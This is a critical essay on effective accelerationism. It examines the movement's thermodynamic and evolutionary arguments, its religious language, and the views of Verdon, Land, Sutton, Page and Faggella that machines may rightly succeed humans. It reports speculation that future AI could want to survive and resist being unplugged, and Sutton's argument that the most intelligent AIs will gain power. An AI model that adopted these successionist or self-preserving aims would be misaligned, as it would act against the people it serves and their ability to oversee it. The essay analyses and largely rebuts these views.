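where B is the height of the barrier and r₀ is a constant for the reaction. Lowering the barrier by 5 kT makes the reaction about 150 times faster, but the amount of free energy it releases stays the same.

England's bound limits a ratio of rates but not the rates themselves, which is awkward for a movement whose main demand is speed. His formula for comparing outcomes also needs a separate factor for accessibility. Kinetics matters in living cells too, which use chemical fuel to assemble microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen them. According to *Negative differential response in chemical reactions* (2018), the success of this kind of assembly depends on sustained dissipation and kinetics rather than on which structure is most stable.

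A faster reaction isn't always more useful. Hydrogen and oxygen can power a car if they react steadily in a fuel cell, but they can blow it up if they react all at once, so engineers have to control the rate. The physics of free energy gives no general reason to prefer a faster reaction.

### From a flask to a planet

England's formula applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives work from outside. The Earth fits this description because it absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no mistake in the derivation but doubts that the formula can predict much about a planet.

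The essay describes an imaginary tree and its soil, sealed off from everything except light and heat. The leaves turn some of the sunlight into sugar, the tree burns the sugar, and the energy leaves as heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would warm the soil and still leave as heat. A tree may change the amount of heat a little, because dark leaves absorb more light than pale sand. But the total depends mostly on how much sunlight arrives, and little on how well the tree uses it.

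Comparing Mercury with the Earth shows the same thing on a larger scale. Mercury is smaller but much closer to the Sun, so the two planets absorb and give off roughly the same amount of solar energy, yet only the Earth has life. Chemistry and temperature explain the difference. They enter England's formula through energy and accessibility, which nobody can calculate for a whole planet. The formula would be very little help to someone who wanted to know whether silicon-based life could arise on a world at 200°C, because they would still have to study the chemistry of silicon.

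The *Notes* apply their claim to the whole universe, which is a further stretch. The theory covers systems that are driven by work from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. A tendency towards higher entropy would also be a strange basis for a universe friendly to life. The Sun has an entropy of roughly 10⁵⁸ units, while a black hole of the same mass has about 10⁷⁷, far more than any civilisation could produce.

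A supporter of e/acc could fairly reply that the theory only has to hold on Earth, where its conditions are met. But they would still need values for energy and accessibility to show that the theory favours a civilisation that builds AI quickly over one that builds it slowly.

### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

The movement bases its argument against central control on a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem concerns fitness, the number of offspring an individual leaves. In the simplest case, where offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness rises in one generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness.

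In a population split equally among three types with fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the average fitness is 1.1 and the variance (the average squared distance from 1.1) is 0.0067. After one generation, the three types make up 30.3, 33.3 and 36.4 percent of the population, and average fitness has risen by 0.0061, which is the variance divided by the original average. If everyone had started with a fitness of 1.1, selection would have changed nothing. The movement is right that a population without variety cannot improve through selection.

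But selection also uses up variety. If no new types appear, the fittest type makes up 83 percent of the population after 20 generations and 99 percent after 50. By then average fitness is rising by only about 0.0001 a generation, and the other two types have almost disappeared. By the theorem's measure, their disappearance is progress, whichever types they are. Average fitness would rise in the same way if companies run by machines outgrew companies run by people, so the theorem gives no reason to expect competition to protect humans.

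Fisher's full theorem is narrower than the version in the *Notes*. It concerns only the variance in fitness that parents pass on to their offspring, and only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from selection. A worsening environment can lower fitness at the same time. The theorem is even harder to apply to firms, since a company that owes its success to luck has nothing to hand down. Fitness also measures copying, which need not benefit anyone else, so a computer virus that infects a million machines counts as very fit.

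Variety also protects a population only when its members can fail separately. If one company's design is bad, that company closes and its rivals carry on. If an error destroyed every company at once, there would be none left to select from. People who want AI to slow down mostly worry about this kind of error, and Fisher's theorem has no bearing on whether to risk it.

### Two quantities called free energy

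Verdon's later argument relies on Friston's variational free energy. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) defines this quantity in terms of probabilities alone, so it has no units, whereas thermodynamic free energy is measured in joules.

Surprise and thermodynamic free energy can change independently. A body temperature of 30°C is very surprising under a model of a human but ordinary under a model of a lizard, so switching models changes the surprise a great deal without transferring any energy. A charged battery, by contrast, contains plenty of thermodynamic free energy whatever anyone believes about it.

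Some philosophers and scientists accuse Friston and his colleagues of confusing a map with its territory. They argue that a physicist may find it useful to describe an object as though it were making inferences, but that this does not show the object makes any. Ramstead and colleagues reply that their theory is a map of those parts of the world that themselves behave like maps. They use "inference" in a minimal sense. If one thing is coupled to another, its state carries information about the other, and they count that as an estimate.

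Their defence may well succeed, but it makes the theory less useful to Verdon. Ramstead and colleagues describe their mathematics as formalising the truism that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average". A theory this general applies to things whether or not they grow, so it gives no reason to expect that whatever lasts will become more intelligent or use more energy.

Many things last without doing either. Some zircon crystals in Western Australia have lasted 4.4 billion years because they are hard and inert. Tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long, survive drought by drying out and almost shutting down their metabolism. Verdon could answer that he cares about things that use energy to maintain themselves, which rules out the crystals. But he would then be adding a preference for energy use that does not follow from the theory of persistence.

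Verdon's claim that knowledge increases free energy is true in the laboratory sense, but the direct effect is tiny. At kT ln 2 of work per bit, a zettabyte (a trillion gigabytes) would yield about 23 joules, enough to lift one kilogram a little over two metres. Knowledge is valuable to a civilisation because people can use it to build things like power stations. This is a good argument for science, but it rests on engineering, and the thermodynamics of information adds almost nothing to it.

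### Which premises stand

It is well established that living things need a supply of free energy, and England's work gives physical support to the idea that exploiting energy well can help a replicator grow. Whether life began through dissipative adaptation is still an open question, though the *Notes* treat it as settled. A reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England as writing in 2015 that the idea should seem "too simple" to be true.

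The claim that the universe exponentially favours matter that captures more free energy does not hold. At most, some driven systems favour outcomes reached by reliably absorbing work, when differences in energy and accessibility don't already determine the outcome. Even then, the system may end up absorbing less work than before.

Evolution is not a special case of this tendency either. Perunov and colleagues emphasised that their argument does not rely on self-replication or natural selection, so they did not derive Darwin's theory from physics. They also thought it meaningless to ask whether a blue whale or the plankton in the same ocean is fitter. A whale uses vastly more energy than a single plankton cell, but this does not imply that whales will replace plankton.

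England's papers add no support to the movement's claims about intelligence and markets. Intelligence helps some animals find food, and prices carry information, but the evidence for both comes from biology and economics. The papers also don't support the suggestion that consciousness appears at a certain scale of intelligence. Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016) reports that England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded. He does not seem to have commented publicly on effective accelerationism.

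Verdon's main defence is that the physics is statistical, so exceptions don't refute it. That is fair up to a point. Insurers can profit from statistical tendencies because they know the rates, but nobody has estimated how strongly thermodynamics favours a large civilisation over a small one, or a fast route to AI over a slow one. Nobody can calculate the factors that such an estimate would require.

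The 2026 version of his argument is stronger because it claims less about what physics shows. A civilisation does need free energy to keep going, and it has to adapt when its surroundings change. But these needs don't determine how much energy is enough or how quickly a civilisation should seek more, and a civilisation run entirely by machines could meet both requirements.

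## The movement's religious language and how seriously it is meant

Guillaume Verdon often talks about effective accelerationism in religious terms. He means something fairly ordinary by some of these terms, but with others he invites people to treat a physical process as the source of their purpose in life.

### Faith, will and the thermodynamic god

The religious vocabulary goes back to July 2022, when Verdon and bayeslord wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". They also wrote about following the "will of the universe" and spreading "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. The quotation marks around "will of the universe" are their own, so they probably did not mean the universe literally wants anything.

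AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, a long Twitter conversation from February 2024, makes it clearer that Verdon wants people to have faith in the market economy, which he usually argues should be left alone. Free-market economists trust markets in much the same way, and people can debate that trust using ordinary evidence. Verdon also uses the word "faith" loosely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, he described a "crisis of faith" early in his career, meaning that he had given up looking for a few equations to describe the whole universe and had decided to build machines instead.

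The "thermodynamic god" is the movement's name for the physical process that it credits with producing life and intelligence. In July 2026, Verdon similarly defined "thermo god" as the generative process behind both. This god has no mind and does not answer prayers. It is also different from the "machine god", a single all-powerful AI that people were arguing about that month. Baruch Spinoza used the word "God" for nature in the seventeenth century, but he denied that nature has any goals. Verdon's god has a preferred direction, towards more intelligence and more energy, a direction that does not follow from physics.

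Verdon told Fridman that thermodynamics is like gravity because people have to obey it even if they don't believe in it. This differs from most religions, whose believers need commandments because they can disobey their god. Verdon's followers can't disobey thermodynamics, but they can fall behind, and he says faster people and societies will then replace them.

Before Forbes identified him in December 2023, Verdon had also described e/acc on Twitter as a "meta-religion", "a form of spirituality", "a hypercognitive biohack" and "not a cult". The whole list is hard to take at face value, but "meta-religion" fits his more sober description of e/acc as a framework people can adapt to their own beliefs.

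By 2026 he preferred to call it a philosophy. In the Manifold interview he said it was "not an ideology", but he also praised Elon Musk for preaching "straight up e/acc gospel" in his plans for SpaceX, and spoke of "converting people in the real world". He said that people who had been depressed about AI often wrote to him that they "were saved". He also used religious words to criticize his opponents, calling the community of AI-safety advocates in Berkeley a "cult" and suggesting that its members risk being "excommunicated" if they change their minds.

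### Hyperstition

"Hyperstition" combines "hyper" and "superstition". The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group around Nick Land at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, used the word for fictions that make themselves real. By December 2021, five months before e/acc began, the word was old enough that a doctoral dissertation, *The Hegemony of Hyperstition* (Martel, 2021), had a chapter called "What Was Hyperstition?".

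Sociologists use a plainer term, "self-fulfilling prophecy", for much the same thing. Robert Merton wrote in 1948 about how a false belief can come true because people act on it, and his best-known example is a run on a bank. A sound bank does not keep enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so if they come to believe that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money, it fails.

Verdon meant e/acc to work like this from the beginning. He said in the AlphaGrowth conversation that he and his friends wanted to engineer a memetic virus, an idea that spreads from person to person, which would "hyperstitially induce" growth. One reason he gave was that friends of friends in effective altruism were becoming depressed about the future, and he said some had killed themselves.

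His warning that people who dwell on an AI catastrophe will steer towards one goes back at least to 2023, when he told Baker-White that "we might engender our own doom by obsessing over it". On Manifold he gave several examples of how this could happen:

- Doomers described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of AI companies recognised an enormously valuable product and set out to build it.
- Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, brought a dispute with the US government on itself by training a model for cybersecurity, when it could simply have made a very intelligent one.
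- Today's AI systems have little interest in their own survival. If later ones do, people who want to unplug them or bomb their data centres could start the very war they fear.

The point about the AI companies is partly right. Worry about AI helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their companies then sped up the technology. But the worry had this effect because the founders responded by building AI. Others responded by campaigning for a pause, and it would be odd to say that they were bringing human-level AI closer in the same way.

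A warning can also prevent what it predicts. In the 1990s, programmers expected many computers to fail on 1 January 2000, so they spent years correcting the dates in old software, and little went wrong. Verdon gave another example, though he meant it to explain why doomers want control. He put a water bottle at the edge of a table and said that anyone worried about it would want to act to remove the uncertainty. Moving the bottle would also stop it from falling.

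Verdon does not follow his own advice about bad futures, either. When the interviewer, Steve Hsu, asked for a nightmare scenario, Verdon said he almost didn't want to think about it, then described a world government that uses a single AI to manipulate everyone. He also imagined a stagnant civilisation that persuades itself it needn't think about asteroids until one wipes it out. So he accepts that ignoring a danger can be fatal. Beliefs can cause a bank run, but they don't change an asteroid's course. People who fear AI think a badly designed system would be dangerous even if everyone were optimistic about it, so hyperstition does not answer their concern.

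The idea resembles religious doctrine in one way. If pessimism helps to cause disasters, critics do harm even when they are right. Verdon has called doomerism a "hyperstitious mind virus" and advised a hypothetical young man to get it out of his brain. But he also told Fridman that e/acc invites scepticism, and he went to Berkeley to argue with people who disagree with him.

### Joke, creed or veneer

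Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, thought Forbes had taken e/acc much too seriously. In December 2023 he described it as a "plucky, pro-technology meme community" with a joke name. He did not consider it a cult or even a movement.

Several facts suggest that the movement's religious language is not meant entirely literally. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos, a pun on Jeff Bezos, and according to The New Atlantis, his launch announcement in May 2022 described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Verdon told Lex Fridman that in the early days "Beff is just the character", who took Verdon's own thoughts and pushed them further. He said on the Manifold podcast that he chose the position farthest from the prevailing one, and posted up to a hundred times a day, because Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes.

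But someone can exaggerate a belief and still hold it. Verdon denied that the character was "kayfabe or LARP", meaning the pretence that wrestlers keep up in the ring or a role-playing game. He had already told Fridman that he and Beff had "fully merged". He once said that another project, a line of digital collectibles that began as an April Fools' joke and then made real money, was "meta-ironic and then became post-ironic", a description that could also fit e/acc.

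The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also condemned Forbes for naming Verdon, rejected Solana's defence. He replied that a meme doesn't involve treating everyone who disagrees as an enemy, demanding that people choose a side, putting badges of loyalty in profiles or publishing several manifestos. Baker-White does quote Verdon as saying that doomers "are instrumental to forces of evil and civilizational decline".

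Mowshowitz's list is good evidence that e/acc is more than a joke, but it shows little about what anyone in the movement believes about the universe. People can wear a group's badges and despise its rivals, as football supporters do, without believing that the universe is on their side. Mowshowitz thought most people who used the label held one of its more reasonable positions.

People who like the cosmic part offer better evidence of a sincere creed. Giulio Prisco, a futurist, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that "we should align with the will of the universe", without the quotation marks Verdon and bayeslord had used. He thinks humanity will eventually have to take new physical forms and become "cosmic engineers". He sees e/acc as reviving the spirit of extropy, an optimistic 1990s philosophy of improving human beings through technology, and of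 cosmism, an older tradition with Russian roots that gives humanity a task on the scale of the universe. But Prisco had held these views for decades, and he said only that he would "perhaps" call himself an e/acc. He also suspected that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics.

Verdon's account of his own life also makes it hard to believe that he is joking. He says that since he was seven or eight his mission has been to understand physics, find the technologies that would do most for the growth of civilisation, and build them. He advises young people to choose their work by how far it would raise civilisation on the Kardashev scale. On Manifold he said he had no need to live for ever, because his influence on culture and technology would outlast him, and "that brings me peace". Many people get a purpose, a guide to conduct and consolation about death from a religion, and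 Verdon seems to get all three from e/acc.

Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, thinks effective accelerationism mostly serves to make money look noble. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argues that it and effective altruism both put a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's old impulses. She says e/acc's scientific terms seem designed to attract technologists, who are inclined to trust anything that sounds scientific. She also finds it suspicious that both philosophies financially benefit the people who hold them, and asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one and concluded that their wealth was indefensible.

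A Verdon post quoted in Mother Jones supports her case. He called donating to charity "a waste", because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and recommended investing in inspiring startups instead. Religions rarely treat investing as a way for followers to do their duty. Verdon himself either already had investors in a startup or would soon need them.

Xenogothic's blog post *Effective Accelerationism* makes a similar charge from the left, calling e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". The blogger still identifies as an accelerationist of an earlier kind, who wanted to get beyond capitalism by intensifying the desires it creates but cannot satisfy. He complains that e/acc has kept the call for speed but abandoned the revolutionary aim. He quotes a tweet in which Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, called himself a moderate Democrat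 and, without mentioning a thermodynamic god, described e/acc as nonpartisan technological optimism aimed at "as much human abundance as possible".

White and Xenogothic are persuasive about what the ideas are useful for, but people can sincerely believe things that benefit them. White's question about billionaires would be a fair test of the movement's donors and investors. It works less well for Verdon, who took a risk when he left Google. He told Fridman that he sold his car, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors. But founders with no philosophy take similar risks in the hope of getting rich.

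Verdon probably believes in the process he calls a god and chooses religious words partly because they spread. He told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has "got to engineer it to be viral". The religious language seems to have no effect on what Tan and others like him want.

### Why such beliefs might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for successionism, the view that AI would be a rightful heir to humanity even if humans died out. He quotes the opening of the *Notes* as an example of the material that contributes to this view.

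Kulveit starts from the theory that the brain is a prediction engine, which is close to the work of Karl Friston that Verdon relies on. When two of a person's beliefs clash, the person feels an unpleasant tension, and an idea that removes the tension tends to spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks AI creates a lot of this tension. People who build AI generally know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to be the heroes of their own lives. They expect machines to surpass them at the skills they are proud of, and they dread the thought of extinction. They want to be on the winning side of history, and they grew up believing that technology makes life better.

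A belief that the machines deserve to inherit the world relieves all of this at once. It makes the builder a hero and the loss of human importance part of a good outcome. Kulveit thinks such a belief can arise without anyone designing it, as people keep recombining old ideas, such as contempt for human weakness or the inevitability of progress, until a combination catches on. He regards successionism as one of the less common results and says many people instead reassure themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for good people to build AI first.

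Kulveit's account is plausible, but he reports no survey or experiment, only a mechanism and some quotations that fit it. He expects the tension to be strongest among people who work closest to advanced AI, so researchers could test his account by surveying whether successionist beliefs are also more common among them. They would have to rule out the possibility that people who already hold such beliefs go to work on AI.

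Verdon's stories of depressed people who felt saved fit the idea that a hopeful belief can spread by relieving distress. The people he described had become optimistic and started companies, but the stories do not show that anyone found relief in the thought of being replaced.

One reader objected that Kulveit could have written much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the beliefs of people who expect doom. Verdon also explains his opponents' views psychologically. He told Hsu's colleague John Greer that people in Berkeley reject e/acc because they would lose their friends and their identity if they changed their minds. These explanations might be correct about why people hold a belief, but they don't show whether it is true.

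### What organised religions have and e/acc lacks

E/acc uses the language of gods and gospel but has very little of a religion's institutional structure. The *Notes* prescribe no worship, prayers, holy days or rites of passage. The closest thing to a gathering in the movement's early days was a Twitter conversation at three in the morning, which Verdon compared to talk around a campfire. According to Techgnosis' *Burning Shore*, the confident school of AI accelerationism has no need for "ancient commandments or scriptural prophecies".

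People join the movement by adding "e/acc" to an online profile and leave by deleting it. Nobody examines a newcomer's beliefs, and no one has the authority to expel a member. Verdon doesn't seem to want that authority. Turing Church reports his view that people can "fork" e/acc, as programmers do when they copy software and take it in a new direction. A strict religion would treat such a departure as heresy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, created a fork in 2023 with d/acc, which prioritizes technologies that help people defend themselves.

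Effective accelerationism has no means of disciplining its adherents, so if one of them took the "will of the universe" as a reason to do something dangerous, no one in the movement would have the authority to forbid it.

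## The view that machines may rightly succeed humans

If the universe favours intelligence in any form, machines may one day develop it further than people can. Some adherents of effective accelerationism think this would be good.

The best case for this view starts from the idea that a mind matters because of what it experiences, whatever it is made of. This case doesn't need thermodynamics. In a standard thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons remain. She talks and behaves as before throughout. It would be strange to care about her pain before the surgery and dismiss it afterwards because her brain is now made of chips.

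Biological life is also badly suited to most of the universe. A trip to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take around 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second. A machine could switch itself off for the journey. Humans also won't keep their present form forever. Even Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which argues against machine succession, accepts that people can't expect humans to look the same in a million years. Humanity will have successors of some kind unless it dies out first. If machines could lead better lives than humans, and in far greater numbers, an impartial observer might well hope that they would.

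This is a serious argument, but its conditions are demanding. The machines must be conscious, their lives must go well, and the gain must justify whatever happens to the people they replace.

### What the founders' text commits its readers to

A person can think it permissible for machines to succeed humans without hoping for it, or hope for it without working toward it. Verdon and bayeslord take all three positions within a few lines of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their statement that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biology commits the reader only to permitting succession. They then claim that consciousness and intelligence will have to move to "non-biological substrates" to reach the stars, which gives anyone who wants that outcome a reason to welcome the move. Finally, they describe working directly on the necessary technology as "one of the best ways" to help intelligence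 grow.

Verdon and bayeslord call this move "transduction", an engineering term for converting a signal from one form to another, as a microphone turns sound into an electric current. The word could describe copying human minds into computers, in which case the people involved might regard themselves as having survived. It could also describe building new minds that aren't based on any particular person, in which case people would be replaced. Verdon and bayeslord don't specify which they mean.

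They never call for humans to die out. They object to keeping humanity "in our current state", an objection humanity could meet by changing and surviving. But they set no conditions on what should happen to people. They argue against staying with the human form "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". A reader who puts that goal above all others should accept human extinction if it leads to more intelligence, but the argument gives no reason to accept it to a reader who values intelligence for what it does for people.

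Verdon and bayeslord call it "awfully anthropocentric" to insist that transhumanism, the project of improving humans through technology, is the only moral path. They expect people to look back on this attitude much as they now look back on geocentrism, the belief that the Sun and planets go round the Earth. The comparison works against anyone who thinks that only humans could ever matter. But Copernicus corrected a mistake about the Earth's position, and people who accepted the correction were no less attached to living here. If a mind's material doesn't affect its worth, human minds are worth no less than silicon ones, which is an argument for sharing the future with machines.

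Verdon and bayeslord's other argument comes from evolution. If every ancestral species had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself", they write, our higher intelligence would never have emerged. This is true, and it is a good reply to someone who thinks no new kind of mind should ever exist. But when a lineage forks, both branches can survive. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged six or seven million years ago, and chimpanzees still exist, though their survival now depends largely on us.

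The argument also relies on the successor's point of view. Mammals did well after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and we can be glad of that without thinking the dinosaurs should have helped bring about their own extinction. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger organisms.

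### Whether conscious machines would win

If the machines that succeeded humans could think but not feel, they would end the consciousness they were supposed to carry to the stars. Verdon and bayeslord address this danger in one sentence of the *Notes*, writing that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligences because these will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious ones. They offer no argument for this, though their hopes for machine succession depend on it.

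Competition can favour consciousness only if consciousness affects what a system does. If a conscious machine and an unconscious one behave identically and use the same amount of energy, no customer or rival can tell them apart, and neither has an advantage. So consciousness would have to improve a machine's performance in a way that no unconscious process could match with as little energy.

There is some evidence that consciousness is useful to humans. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the brain's visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their field of view. When pressed to guess, they can often point to an object there, but they seldom use this ability without prompting. Conscious sight therefore seems to do something that unconscious sight does less well.

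However, this evidence concerns how evolution built one kind of brain, and engineers may find other ways to do the same work. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Verdon could answer that chess is a narrow skill and that only a general intelligence needs to be conscious. He may be right, but he still has to prove that general intelligence requires consciousness.

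The leading theories of consciousness disagree about whether competition would produce conscious machines. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Such broadcasting is useful, so if the theory is correct, competition might well produce conscious machines. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. A conventional computer therefore has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs, even one that perfectly imitates a conscious brain. If this theory is correct, conscious machines would need special hardware and would have no advantage over ordinary computers that did the same job.

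Competition could even work against consciousness. Suppose that conscious and unconscious machines start out in equal numbers, and that the unconscious ones multiply 1 percent faster in each generation because they devote no resources to experience. After 1,000 generations there would be about 21,000 unconscious machines for every conscious one. If consciousness gave a 1 percent advantage instead, the ratio would be reversed, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

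Even if conscious beings would outcompete unconscious ones in the long run, they might not survive long enough to do so. If the machines that displaced humans were all unconscious, there might be no conscious rivals left. Consciousness would then have to arise again, as it once did in animals, and the machines might prevent that.

Verdon and bayeslord conjecture that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale. If so, the problem would disappear, because a sufficiently advanced machine could not be a zombie, meaning intelligent but not conscious. But nobody has identified the threshold, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine has crossed it. Free energy capture is not such a test. The aliens in Steve Hsu's thought experiment judge a civilisation by its share of the Sun's energy, so they would rate a solar system full of zombies just as highly as one full of conscious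 beings. Nick Bostrom has compared a future without consciousness to a Disneyland with no children.

If machines cannot be conscious, letting them succeed humans could destroy the consciousness that succession was supposed to spread. Someone who wants consciousness to spread therefore has good reason to go more slowly and find out whether machines can be conscious before handing anything over to them.

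### Nick Land and the end of the human

Verdon and bayeslord took the phrase "technocapital singularity" from a tradition with no commitment to preserving consciousness. Nick Land used it in "Meltdown", a 1994 talk at the University of Warwick, where he also said that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". A year earlier he had described capitalism as an artificial intelligence invading from the future and assembling itself from "enemy resources". Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker article, identifies the enemy as humanity. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's concept of capital, traces the idea of this alien intelligence partly to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari.

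Land wanted to attack human vanity. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in Aeon, explains that around 1988 he thought a revolt against capitalism would be the best way to stop people acting as though the universe revolved around them. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do this better, because it was on its way to producing an intelligence that would dwarf human intelligence. In his own introduction to accelerationism, Land writes that "the auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is", meaning that it works by continually destroying and rebuilding itself. He does not expect it to collapse and give way to something gentler.

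The founders of e/acc kept Land's view of capitalism as a form of intelligence, along with some of his vocabulary, but drew a different conclusion. Land sees human desire as a vessel for a process that people don't control, so it hardly matters whether anyone helps. Verdon thinks people can make a good future more likely by believing in it and building it. Marc Andreessen departs even further from Land, writing in a passage of his manifesto quoted in *The no-human future* that "the techno-capital machine works for us".

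Land's position has softened little. In early 2026 about a hundred people, many of them young, gathered at a San Francisco mansion to hear him speak. Several told a reporter they worked for AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The musician Grimes asked him whether machines could serve human ends or would eat the universe, and said she felt an urge to make it all stop. Kritik Bakis reports that Land predicted AI "will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

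Land is bleaker than the founders of e/acc, but in one respect more consistent. If techno-capital is an impersonal process, there is no obvious reason for it to preserve what people care about. Verdon and bayeslord expect it to preserve consciousness, but only because they think zombies will lose. Without that premise, their posthumanism is much closer to Land's than its cheerful tone suggests.

### Succession without thermodynamics

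Some of the best-known advocates of machine succession make no use of the movement's physics. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. That September, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

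1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last is the most important, and it is less obvious than it looks. Among humans, power has often gone to people with armies or inherited titles, who could hire clever advisers. But a superintelligence might surpass people by much more than any person surpasses another, and chimpanzees' strength has not given them power over us. The first step doesn't rule out agreement on a single technology. Governments with no common view of the world phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those were far easier to give up than AI would be.

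Sutton expects power to pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. In the second case, humanity would continue in some form rather than be replaced by machines.

Sutton argues separately that people should take pride in succession, since showing that it will happen would not show that it is right. Speaking from "the point of view of the universe", he describes a history in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now producing designed minds. Humans can make children without understanding how a child's intelligence works, but Sutton thinks designers who understand intelligence will be able to change it deliberately, and that AIs will then design other AIs.

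This idea doesn't describe today's AI very well. Engineers train large neural networks on data and often can't explain why the networks behave as they do. Engineers can copy a network perfectly without understanding it, which Sutton considers typical of the age he thinks is ending.

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers to fear. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation that was going to become Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already have little control over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". He said humanity's record is far from perfect, though it may be the best there has been. He also thought people should not feel entitled to the future just because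 they got here first. But he agreed with Patel that children need good principles, and added that change should be voluntary.

If Sutton means that most people must consent to succession, it is a long way off. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) asserts that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligent machines to take over. Torres cites no survey, but it is hard to imagine a fair vote going the other way.

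Sutton sounded less cautious in an interview with the author David A. Price, whose October 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal named advocates of this kind "Cheerful Apocalyptics". According to the long extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did wrong. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans were "holding the universe back", he thought it would be OK. It is hard to see how humans being wiped out in this way could be voluntary. In both interviews Sutton argued mainly from intelligence and from how interesting the universe might become, so his argument depends less than Verdon's on the successors being able to feel anything.

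The evidence for Google co-founder Larry Page's views is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued passionately that digital life is the next step in "cosmic evolution", that restraining digital minds would be wrong, and that the best minds should be allowed to win. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, places the conversation at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, while Slashdot gives 2017, the year the book came out. Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans, but Musk is not a neutral witness, because he fell out with Page over AI and later co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. If Tegmark reported the argument accurately, it is flawed, because minds can win a contest through speed or ruthlessness without being the best in any moral sense.

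### The Worthy Successor symposium

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs the AI research firm Emerj, has done more than Sutton or Page to organise people around the idea. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", a machine so far beyond humans that people would want it to take over. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox sent a reporter, who agreed to name only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American policy on AI.

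In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience bliss that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He mocked the idea of tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes". (He had told Price, more crudely, that the permanent home of moral value would not be opposable thumbs.) The audience applauded loudly.

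Faggella asks what people should do if AI turns out to be a better carrier of consciousness, whereas Verdon and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, assume that competition will make it one. The cosmologist Martin Rees appears on Faggella's podcast in an episode whose title makes the condition explicit, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Faggella and Wright (2026), a writer on evolution and religion, spent part of a recorded conversation on whether an AI's sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid. An adherent who took these conditions seriously would need a way to check them before building the successor.

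Over drinks afterwards, the guests differed in what they wanted. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, though he expected only some people to survive. A researcher from a large AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing, but the same reasoning would imply that the ancient Romans live on in their surviving books.

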